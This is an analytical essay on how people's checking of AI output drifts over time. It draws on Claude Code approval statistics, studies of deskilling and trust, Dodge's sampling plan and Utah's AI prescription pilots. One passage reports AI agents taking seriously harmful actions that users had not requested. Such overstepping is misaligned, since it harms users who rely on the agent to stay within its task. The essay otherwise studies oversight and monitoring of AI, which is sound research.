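Default settings also affect usage figures. When Anthropic collected the February figures, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed a setting. A user who had always wanted less supervision would seem to have grown more trusting when she found that setting and changed it. The automated reviewer has been the default for most subscribers since August 2026, so many new users will now approve few actions themselves from the first day, whatever they think of the agent.

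The models also improved, which would justify checking them somewhat less. Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell 39% between August and December 2025, from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Whether the staff cut back too far depends partly on where that success rate started. A rise from 30% to 60% would mean 43% fewer failures, roughly in line with the drop in interventions, but a rise from 10% to 20% would mean only 11% fewer.

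The longest 0.1% of the agent's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so better models are probably not the whole explanation for the agent's growing independence. Ordinary use did not change comparably, and the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled.

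### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the proposed actions if 97% of them were fine. The experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence of inattention, because the testers approved most of the commands that Anthropic had made dangerous.

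The approval rate has risen, though, from the 93% reported in Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* to 97%. Users may be reading the prompts less, or the agent may be proposing fewer bad actions. The mix of prompts and users has probably also changed, since people who switch prompts off are no longer counted.

Users have better reasons to read an agent's plans than its commands. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and the user knows best what she wants done. If 39% of plans need changing, a plan takes two minutes to read, and a bad one wastes 20 minutes, then careful reading saves nearly eight minutes per plan on average, about four times the time spent reading. Reading every command is a much worse use of time if dangerous commands are rare and the user misses most of them.

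Plans are also easier to judge. They are usually in ordinary language and arrive before the work begins, when changing direction wastes little work. Command prompts arrive in the middle of a task, sometimes dozens in a day, and understanding one may require technical knowledge. After a long run of harmless commands, people have little reason to expect the next one to be different, and they don't see a comparable run of acceptable plans.

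Part of the gap may arise because users can ask for a plan before the agent starts, and those who do presumably intend to read it. Many rejections are also probably requests for something different rather than discoveries of an error. Careful reading of plans doesn't make up for careless reading of commands, because an agent with a sensible plan for tidying up a project can still delete the wrong folder while carrying it out.

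Many users no longer see some of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is much the same. Even if these two percentages refer only to users with rules, about a quarter of active users have approved almost everything in advance.

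The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% of users had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

Standing approval rules can make a brief lapse permanent. A tired user who approves one command without reading it may read the next one. If she clicks "don't ask again" instead, she won't see another prompt of that kind, and nothing reminds her to reconsider when she starts on riskier work. She may approve 20 such rules one at a time without ever deciding how much checking should remain.

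It is uncertain how much protection these users gave up. Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Serious harm can therefore occur even when users approve actions by hand. The difference between the rates does not show that the automated reviewer prevented harm, because users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work and flagged sessions are not typical.

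### Planners, chess players and students

Logs record what people did, but seldom why. For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Patricia Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics professionals who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. They had come to trust the system even though they could clearly describe its flaws. This finding comes closer than any other field evidence to showing lasting partial trust.

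However, such a study could easily miss people who had given up on the system or left the job. Interviews also cannot establish how many of the system's bad plans the professionals caught, so their checking may have declined while their trust stayed stable.

Frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted the professionals' trust, because the changes made it harder to understand and control. This fits Lee and See's observation that operators recover their trust in a faulty machine once they learn to work around the fault. An update can make that knowledge outdated. If the analyst has learned that her system misreads termination clauses, a new version that reads them well but misreads payment terms could leave her checking the wrong clauses for a while, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

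The professionals also overrode some of the system's correct decisions because they wanted to protect their colleagues' well-being. A usage log would record these as rejections, and a researcher might mistake them for distrust. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, and some of those rejections may also have reasons other than distrust.

In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) used records from the chess site Lichess, covering 52,251 people and 403,010 games against computer opponents over more than five years. After a game, players could ask a chess program far stronger than any human to assess every move. In this setting the AI checks the human's moves, but the player still has to choose whether to look for mistakes.

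Players asked for this analysis after 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses, although the losses presumably contained more mistakes. Stronger players were more willing to examine their losses. Riedl and Bogert attribute much of the avoidance to periods when players were less motivated. If people check AI output in the same way, they will check it when they are motivated and expect good news, and stop during a bad week, when they have the most reason to check.

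Players who used the analysis seemed to improve, but the improvement disappeared once Riedl and Bogert accounted for motivation. Keen players asked for more feedback and would have got better anyway. To separate the effect of feedback from that of motivation, Riedl and Bogert used differences in access, such as whether players had discovered the feature yet and how many games other people analysed that day. The correction is imperfect, because keen players probably discover the feature sooner. The Claude Code figures have the same problem with motivation, since users with 750 sessions differ from newcomers in more than experience.

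The average player contributed fewer than eight games, so even this five-year record provides little evidence of how most individuals change. De Jong adds that the studies of planners and chess players track reliance rather than independent skill, though the chess study did measure how well people played on their own.

Many students in one study, by contrast, hardly used the AI at all. For *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) replaced university students' usual study partners with ChatGPT for 30 minutes in autumn 2023 while the students answered quiz questions. In the 315 conversations analysed, 182 students followed ChatGPT's advice about 52% of the time.

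The students' apparently moderate reliance was not very selective. According to the study's counts, they followed 62% of the advice that was correct and relevant, and 54% of the advice that was wrong. Another AI model did most of the labelling, and one result casts doubt on the labels. Students who followed wrong advice ended with the right answer in 17 of 30 cases, compared with only 65 of 131 for those who followed correct, relevant advice. Either some labels were wrong, or the advice often covered only part of the problem.

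Of the 182 students, 87 used ChatGPT for one question and then stopped. Two-thirds of their answers to that question were wrong, compared with 54% of the answers from students who used it more than once. This fits the hot stove effect, in which people abandon a tool after one bad experience. But teaching assistants graded the quizzes, so students may not have known how they had done when they stopped. Some may have run out of time or not needed help. The sessions were also too short to show whether the students came back to ChatGPT later.

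### How losing skill could cause drift

A person who catches fewer errors gains less from checking, so losing practice could itself cause drift. Suppose the analyst used to catch 90% of the errors in the summaries she checked, but catches only 71% after a year of reading few contracts. If 3.5% of the summaries are wrong, and each check and each missed error takes as much time as before, checking now takes slightly more time than it saves.

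The system would also appear to have improved, because she would now find about 2.5 errors in every 100 summaries she checks, down from about 3.2. She could sincerely say that she checks less because the system makes fewer mistakes. Checking less would then give her even less practice. This kind of drift is especially hard to notice because it looks like a justified response to evidence.

The best-known field evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of each procedure determined whether the AI was on. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three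 months after.

Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is a relative fall of about a fifth, the same as the analyst's fall from 90% to 71%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinical skill loss.

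The researchers looked back at records from two periods, so the season, the mix of patients or some other trend could have caused part of the fall in the detection rate. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas per procedure did not fall.

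The change was also puzzlingly fast. These doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They performed 734 procedures with AI during the period analysed, or about 39 each, on top of some in an initial familiarisation phase. It would be surprising if so little exposure had erased a skill built up over decades. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully when the AI was off. A lapse of attention could begin much sooner than a loss of skill, and might also be easier to reverse.

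In comments published by The Hospitalist, the researchers called the fall "a genuine change in behavior" and said that it was larger at centres with higher initial detection rates. They had expected experienced doctors to be less affected. But chance alone tends to produce larger falls at centres with higher initial rates, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three.

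A later trial in Norway did not find a similar loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
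|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the trial makes a loss as large as the main Polish estimate unlikely, but their detection rate could have fallen to about 23% undetected. The evidence on the inexperienced doctors is weaker because three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and ordinary learning during the trial could have hidden some loss.

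The two studies also tested different situations, since the Norwegian doctors gave up the AI altogether while the Polish doctors had it only on some days. People may search less carefully when they know they will have the AI again soon. Training with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, but the study included only six doctors.

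None of these studies measured how well doctors catch the AI's mistakes, the skill that partial trust depends on. Endoscopists also keep practising while the AI is on, because they still steer the instrument and watch the screen. The analyst may go weeks without reading a whole contract, so she could lose more skill than they did.

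## Surveys and interviews on trust and checking

Researchers surveyed more than 1,000 Americans six times over ten months and found that people became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or disclose information to it, according to a summary by WRKdefined, a podcast network. Willingness to delegate fell most clearly for personal activities and held fairly steady for professional writing. If familiarity alone pushed people toward full reliance, they should have become more willing to delegate.

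WRKdefined interprets this as calibration, which may be too generous, because the summary includes no measure of how well the AI did these tasks. Someone might stop using a chatbot for condolence letters because she thinks a friend deserves her own words, even if the chatbot writes such letters well.

The study is very probably a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute, since the dates, sample and questions match. The panel surveyed the same people repeatedly from September 2024 to July 2025, according to Henestrosa (2025) in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*. According to Luther and Kimmerle's *Handing over the Pen?*, it measured willingness to delegate by asking participants to choose, on a four-point scale, how much AI assistance they wanted with eight personal and professional writing tasks. In the first survey, people who found AI trustworthy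 or human-like were more willing to delegate, but those who considered it intelligent were not.

WRKdefined gives no effect sizes, so the fall could have been slight or large. Individuals could also have changed while the average for professional writing held steady, if equal numbers of people moved one step up and one step down the scale. A panel can detect such movements. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes analyses of the IWM data that separate changes within each person from lasting differences between people. One of them tests whether losses have a larger effect than gains.

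About half the participants had left by the end. Henestrosa counts 1,007 people in the first survey and 514 in the last, while Ehrhardt gives 434 for the last. Average willingness could have fallen because enthusiasts dropped out, without anyone changing their mind. But their departure should also have lowered willingness to delegate professional writing, unless they were unusually keen only on personal uses.

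The survey's entry rules create a bias in the other direction. The questionnaire for the last round, IWM's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, ended immediately for anyone who neither used AI nor was open to using it in the next couple of months. The panel can therefore show people becoming more selective, but it would miss many of those who gave up AI for good.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, report that over three surveys in six months, daily use of AI rose while confidence in verifying its answers fell. But the change may reflect differences in who answered. The first survey had 21 participants and the second had 36, so at least 15 people in the second had not taken part in the first.

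### Rising use without rising trust

Most yearly polls are repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters ask a new sample of people the same question each time. They show how a population's answers have changed, but not which people changed their answers.

In the United States, polls show more people using AI without a matching rise in trust. EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* reports a survey of nearly 2,500 adults aged 18 to 28, in which 74% had used a chatbot in the past month, up from 58% in 2025. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but still higher than in 2023 and 2024. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* describes adoption as well ahead of confidence, based on the consultancy's second yearly survey, which covered more than 18,000 people in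 23 markets.

Gallup asked about businesses, however. The analyst could distrust her bank's use of AI and still trust her own system to extract figures, so a fall in trust in companies is weak evidence that people have become more careful with chatbots.

Even a question about users' trust in their own chatbot could mislead, because the group of users changes. Suppose that 58 people in 100 used one in 2025 and 60% of them trusted it. A year later, all 58 still use it and feel the same, but 16 more people have started using it, and only 40% of them trust it. Trust among users has then fallen from 60% to 56%. A panel, which surveys the same people each time, would show that the original users' trust had not changed.

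The share of people who have ever used AI doesn't show how many have stopped. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. That 72% includes anyone who tried a chatbot once, disliked the answer and never returned. Use in the past month is a better measure, but it doesn't distinguish people who ask AI for recipes from people who give AI their tax returns.

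People can also have good reasons to use a system they don't trust much. IWM's *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026) summarises Ehrhardt's doctoral thesis, which found that people often consider AI riskier and less trustworthy than human experts but still prefer it in some situations. Trust and acceptance did not automatically lead people to delegate to AI. Their decisions depended more on a general willingness to transfer responsibility to a machine. Like self-confidence in the older experiments on machinery, this willingness could lead two people with equal trust to use a system differently.

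Some doubts about AI also concern its effect on users rather than its accuracy. In the survey that EMARKETER reports, 79% of young adults worried that AI makes people lazier and 65% that it weakens critical thinking. Someone with these worries might write more of her essays herself but not check any more of the answers she gets from AI.

### How people describe their limits

When people can answer in their own words, many describe something like partial trust. In an online survey with open questions, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 2025) asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. Only six of the 187 participants who used language models expressed unrestricted trust.

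About 11% of the users said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. This makes sense if "trust" means willingness to act without checking. The user would then have roughly the same confidence in both cases but require more checking when a mistake would matter. Taken literally, as confidence that the information is true, the two figures are incoherent, because an answer does not become less likely to be true when more depends on it.

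Encounters with hallucinations left trust unchanged for 49% of the users, lowered it slightly for 20% and lowered it significantly for 31%. Unchanged trust could mean that a person already expected errors and allowed for them, or that they had never noticed any. Of all the users, 18% said they had not experienced hallucinations and 14% were unsure, and one acknowledged that they might have been affected without noticing. People who seldom check will find fewer errors to report, so their trust may stay steady because they miss the errors that would lower it.

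The survey itself changed some answers. Ryser and colleagues showed participants an example of a hallucination, and a few who had not known about the problem seem to have lost trust immediately. One was alarmed because they had already used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, and wondered whether to stop using it altogether. A follow-up a month later could have shown whether this person stopped, began comparing summaries with the originals or went back to accepting them.

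Interviews with students suggest how a limit on trust can form. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), Bouyzourn and Birch surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and interviewed four. Ishaan, a postgraduate, began to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that some did not exist. He kept using it for basic jobs such as correcting grammar. Tom, an undergraduate, came to trust ChatGPT more after checking its answers and finding them accurate or close enough, but he said, "I still wouldn't trust it fully for important tasks".

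Checking therefore lowered one student's trust and raised the other's, and both ended up with partial trust. Their accounts fit the idea that checking gives people evidence that keeps their trust from becoming extreme. But each student described the past in a single interview, and people may remember their past as more orderly than it was. The interviews also don't show whether Tom still checks anything now that his trust has grown.

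In the survey, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for the others. Regular use may build trust, or trust may affect how often students use it. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less (3.06) than those who said they did not or were unsure (3.35), although these self-ratings may be inaccurate.

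Trust also varied by task. It was highest for coding and summarising and among the lowest for generating citations. High trust in summaries could be a problem for the analyst, since errors in summaries are harder to notice than errors in code.

These limits might not last. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants considered hypothetical everyday scenarios instead of using real agents. The paper calls for longer studies of whether people keep the same limits after an agent has succeeded or failed. Someone who sincerely says that an agent must never send an email without approval may change her mind after approving 200 harmless ones.

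### Checking as a habit

If people check a system's answers only because they distrust it, they should gradually stop checking after a long run of good answers, but a checking habit that doesn't depend on distrust could continue as trust grows. *Verification Without Distrust* tested for a link between trust and checking by surveying 153 people, most of whom used chatbots every day. Respondents rated their agreement with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it".

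About 67% agreed that they double-check, and 37% agreed that they generally trust the answers. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), where 0 means no linear link and −1 would mean a perfect linear decrease in checking as trust rises. The interval rules out a strong tendency for more trusting users to say they check less.

The survey makes it unlikely that trust largely determines how much these people say they check, but a weaker link remains possible. Five participants gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, which suggests that they weren't reading them. Such answers make trust and checking seem to rise together. Without these five people, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Single questions are also noisy measures, and noise pulls correlations toward zero.

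A survey taken at one time also can't show what happens as a person's trust grows. Suppose the analyst's trust rises from 2 to 4 out of 5 over a year, and she cuts her weekly checks from 40 to 20. A more cautious colleague checks more and has learned from it that the system is good. Over the same year, the colleague's trust rises from 3 to 5, and the weekly checks fall from 60 to 40. At the start and at the end, the person with more trust checks more, even though both check less as their trust grows. In a larger office, differences between people could cancel out the changes within each person and produce a correlation near zero between trust and checking.

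The participants' choices about what to check do look like a routine. When asked what they always verify, 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers, 48% work-related output and 37% creative ideas. Only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. A rule such as "look up every date" can be easier to keep than a resolution to be careful, because it doesn't require a judgement each time. But a routine that doesn't change with the user's trust may also not change when the system gets worse, unless the user checks more after finding more errors.

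Checking also seems less rewarding than other ways of controlling a chatbot. Satisfaction correlated at 0.48 with asking it to rephrase or improve an answer, but at only 0.21 with double-checking, and the second correlation was not significant on a rank-based measure. Asking again can immediately produce a better answer, whereas a check that finds no error leaves the user with the answer she already had. Checking could therefore be the first habit users drop under a deadline.

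The sample limits how far these results apply. Participants volunteered through technology-oriented online communities, and about 70% were students, most of them in computing or engineering. Nearly half chose the midpoint when asked whether they generally trust the answers. Some may trust chatbots partially, others may trust them completely on some subjects and not at all on others, and others may have no opinion.

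### Reported and actual checking

Other surveys seem to show much less checking. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), that survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 58% of employees deliberately used AI at work. Ryser and colleagues also cite a 2025 EY survey in which fewer than one in three users regularly verified AI-generated content. In Germany the figure was 27%.

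These figures conflict less than they appear to. The analyst relies on 80 results a week without verifying them, so she belongs with the 66%. She also verifies 20 results a week, so she could truthfully say that she regularly verifies AI output. The 66% figure doesn't distinguish her from someone who checks nothing, or from someone who skips one check a month. Ryser and colleagues also word the finding in two ways, as relying on output without verifying it and as trusting it without checking. An employee with a deadline may rely on unverified output without trusting it.

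People may also overstate how much they check because checking sounds responsible, or they may count things that are barely checks. Someone who says they "double-check" a contract summary might open the contract, reread the summary, or ask the chatbot whether it is sure. People who do any of these can give the same survey answer, but only those who open the contract are likely to find a missing clause.

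Self-reports are especially poor at revealing drift, because a person asked how often she checks is likely to describe her policy even if her practice has changed. The analyst who checked 20 results in January and 9 in June might say "about one in five" both times, and a survey that asked her every two months would then show stable partial trust.

People also misjudge other aspects of their AI use. In three experiments with 2,691 participants, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people often chose AI help with simple tasks, such as arithmetic, even when it was inefficient, and overestimated its benefits. If the analyst overestimates the time her system saves, she may also misremember how much of that time she spends checking.

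Researchers seldom compare what people say with what they do. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most studies of delegation measure intentions, adoption or self-reported use, not observed reliance in consequential decisions. In *Verification Without Distrust*, 67% of participants said they preferred to approve a chatbot's actions in advance, whereas about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had given it standing permission to run certain commands. The figures come from different people using different products, so the contrast doesn't measure how much people exaggerate their caution.

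A firm could measure the gap between reported and actual checking by asking its analysts how many of their last ten summaries they compared with the contract, then comparing their answers with how often they opened the files. Repeating this every few months with the same people would show whether their reports stay the same while their checking declines. Even an accurate count of checks wouldn't give the detection rate, because people can't report the errors they missed.

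## Trials and working examples of rules that keep checking going

In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for inspecting goods as they came off a production line. An analyst who adopted it would check every result until 30 in a row were right, then check one in ten at random. If a check found an error, she would go back to checking every result until another 30 in a row were right.

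Under the plan, she checks less while the results are good and more when they get worse. She doesn't need to say how far she trusts the system or know its error rate.

### How much checking the plan requires

Suppose 5% of the results are wrong and her checks catch every error. The chance that 30 results in a row are right is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so she will usually find a few errors before she completes a run of 30, with an average of (1 − 0.21)/0.21, or about 3.7. At one error in every 20 results, finding that many takes about 73 results.

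She then starts sampling. Each result has a 10% chance of being picked and a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance of both is 0.5%. Sampling therefore lasts 200 results on average, of which she checks 20. Over the whole cycle she checks 93 results out of 273, or 34%. For any error rate *p*, the formula is

share checked = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *p*)^30).

This means she checks 13% of results at a 1% error rate and 99% at 20%. If her checks are accurate and the errors fall at random, the wrong results that get past her average at most about 3.5% of all results, with the peak when the system is wrong between 6% and 7% of the time. A worse system makes more errors, but she also checks nearly everything it produces. Dodge designed the plan to guarantee a limit of this kind.

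The plan also prevents her from giving up checking and never learning that she was wrong to stop, because even after a lucky run she still checks one result in ten. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 20% while she is checking one in ten, she will find an error after 50 results on average, or half a week's work. By then, about nine wrong results will have reached clients.

If she knew the error rate, under the threshold rule she would check everything or nothing, and Dodge's plan would waste some of her time. At a 1% error rate, with 3-minute checks and a loss of 120 minutes per uncaught error, her 13 weekly checks take about 24 minutes more than they save, but they help her find out when the system gets worse.

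A bigger difficulty is that finding errors makes more work for her. At a 5% error rate, each error she finds while sampling leads to another 73 checks on average, which take more than three and a half hours. So she has a good reason to call a small mistake a matter of style, or not to look very hard. In 1951 Dodge and Mary Torrey published milder versions of the plan, one of which restores full checking only if a second error turns up soon after the first. A firm could also have software hold back the results, so that the analyst can't skip the return to full checking during a busy week.

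### When the checks miss most errors

The plan responds only to errors that the analyst finds. Suppose she catches 13.6% of them, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected. A system that is wrong 20% of the time will then seem to her to be wrong 2.7% of the time. She will soon see 30 results in a row that seem right, and will settle at checking about 20% of the system's results instead of 99%.

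| Error rate | Checked, if she catches all errors | Wrong results that get through | Checked, if she catches 13.6% | Wrong results that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.9% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 34% | 3.3% | 12% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 99% | 0.2% | 20% | 19.4% |

In the worst case, 97% of the errors reach clients. Her manager would see nothing wrong in the log, which would show clean runs followed by conscientious sampling. Requiring her to check everything would not help much. A rule can set how often she checks but not how well, so 86% of the errors would still get through.

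The plan can fail even if her checks are better than this. At the same 20% error rate, 12% of the errors get through if she catches 90% of those she checks, but 71% do if she catches 45%.

### Utah's prescription pilots

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults, with physician review reduced in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

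The state has kept the stakes low by limiting the system to preapproved topical treatments and excluding severe acne. A physician who finds a mistake a day late can usually still correct it, so review after the fact is more defensible here than it would be for a drug that can do harm with one dose.

Utah's stages end after a number of patients, whereas Dodge's full checking ends only after a run without errors. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. If physicians disagree with 4%, they will object to about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the pilot can still move on. Under Dodge's plan, they would need about 60 reviews on average to get 30 agreements in a row. Later disagreements would keep bringing full review back, so in the long run they would review about 27% of prescriptions. (Clinicians also disagree with one another, so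 not every disagreement is an error by the system.)

A hundred patients are also too few to reveal rare harm. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing it in the first 100 patients and a 45% chance in the first 600.

The conditions for tightening oversight again are less clear than the conditions for loosening it. The state's contract with the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), binds the company to a safety protocol in an attached schedule, which is where a rule for going back a stage would belong. Under the contract's general terms, the company or the Office's director can amend that protocol, but only with written approval signed by every party, including the company. An amendment therefore requires someone to notice a problem, argue for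 a change and collect the signatures, whereas in Dodge's plan one error is enough to restore full checking.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets an AI system renew prescriptions. Its design is closer to Dodge's. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician verifies the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and reviewers then sample about 10% at random. Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also mentions a stage in which physicians review 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards.

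We can't yet tell from the pilot whether sampling works, because a practitioner was still authorising every request when Tanner (2026) reported on it in November in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had urged the state to suspend the program immediately, warning that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. This objection is about what reviewers check, since a reviewer could confirm that every renewal matches the patient's record without asking whether the patient should still be taking the drug.

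A Utah draft law for the 2027 session would define "meaningful review" of AI output. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed provider would have to evaluate each output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. Checking only a sample of outputs, or reviewing them afterwards, would not count. The draft also excludes review by clinicians who are overloaded, rushed or poorly informed about the case.

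Systems without meaningful review could still operate under a temporary state agreement, so the draft would not necessarily end the acne pilot. But the draft's exclusion of overloaded reviewers would be hard to enforce. An inspector can count a clinician's cases and time each review, but a clinician who spends two minutes on a case may not be looking for the right thing.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

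A person who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three requirements with 199 people: answering before seeing the AI's advice, waiting for the advice, and asking for it. These requirements reduced over-reliance more than simply explaining the AI's advice did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

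de Jong notes that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. In a later experiment by de Jong and others, people engaged with this kind of exercise when they felt able to reason out the answer and otherwise relied on the AI. It therefore does least for a user who is out of her depth.

Answering before seeing an AI's advice can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

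For the analyst, answering first means reading the contract before the summary, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save. She could do it only for the contracts she samples. Suppose this doubles the length of a check from 3 to 6 minutes and raises her detection rate from 45% to 90%. An hour of checking then catches the same number of errors as before, because she makes half as many checks but each is twice as likely to catch an error. But she gets a much better estimate of the error rate, which any rule like Dodge's depends on.

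The law might give professionals a lasting reason to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in *Nature Health* in which people judged a malpractice case against a radiologist. About 75% sided against the radiologist who had read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Fear of a lawsuit may last longer than enthusiasm for a new procedure, but it could also lead professionals to document a first reading they barely did.

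Employers have reasons to drop the requirement to answer first. De Jong points out that professionals with productivity targets have little time for slower decisions, and that a rival tool without the extra step will look more efficient. In addition, most of the evidence for answering first comes from single sessions.

### Assistants that adapt to the user's trust

An assistant could add the extra friction only when the user needs it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave lay people science questions and gave doctors descriptions of invented patients to diagnose. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

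The researchers looked at cases in which the doctor had first disagreed with the AI. When doctors reported high trust, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when they reported lower trust. When they reported low trust, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when they reported higher trust. These gaps may partly reflect differences between the doctors themselves, because the same doctor did not necessarily report both high and low trust.

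In other groups, the assistant changed its behaviour when users' trust was high or low. If a user's last rating was above 8, it gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced acceptance of wrong answers at those moments by 10–23%, depending on the task. If the rating was below 5, the assistant explained why its answer might be right, which reduced rejection of correct answers by 13–31%. Users' final answers became more accurate in both cases.

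Lay people with high trust in the AI also relied on it more appropriately when they had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer. Telling distrustful people that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds made little difference.

Explanations and counter-arguments generally worked less well when the assistant always showed them. In one version of the science task, highly trusting people were worse off with constant counter-arguments than with none. This is a bad sign for long-term use, because someone whose trust stays above 8 for months would see the counter-arguments every time.

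The method also depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from people's behaviour but could not do it accurately enough, so the assistant has to keep asking. Their participants learned the right answer after every problem, whereas the analyst does not. A company that earns money when people use its AI has more reason to adopt the explanations that increase reliance than the counter-arguments that reduce it.

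### Planted errors

Airport screeners work under a rule that tests how well they check bags. Software occasionally inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. The airport learns how many of these fake weapons each screener catches, and screeners see targets more often than they would from real threats alone.

This has some experimental support. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and co-workers tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most failed, but after a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback, people missed fewer targets through a stretch with few targets and no feedback. The experiments took place in laboratory sessions, so they don't show whether the benefit would last over years of work at a checkpoint.

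The analyst's firm could have a colleague plant one error in each of two summaries she is due to check each week. If she caught 20 of the first 25 planted errors, after about three months, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 61% to 91%. After a year, with 80 caught out of 100, the range would narrow to 71–87%. One analyst's score is therefore too uncertain for quick decisions, but a firm with ten analysts could measure their average rate within weeks.

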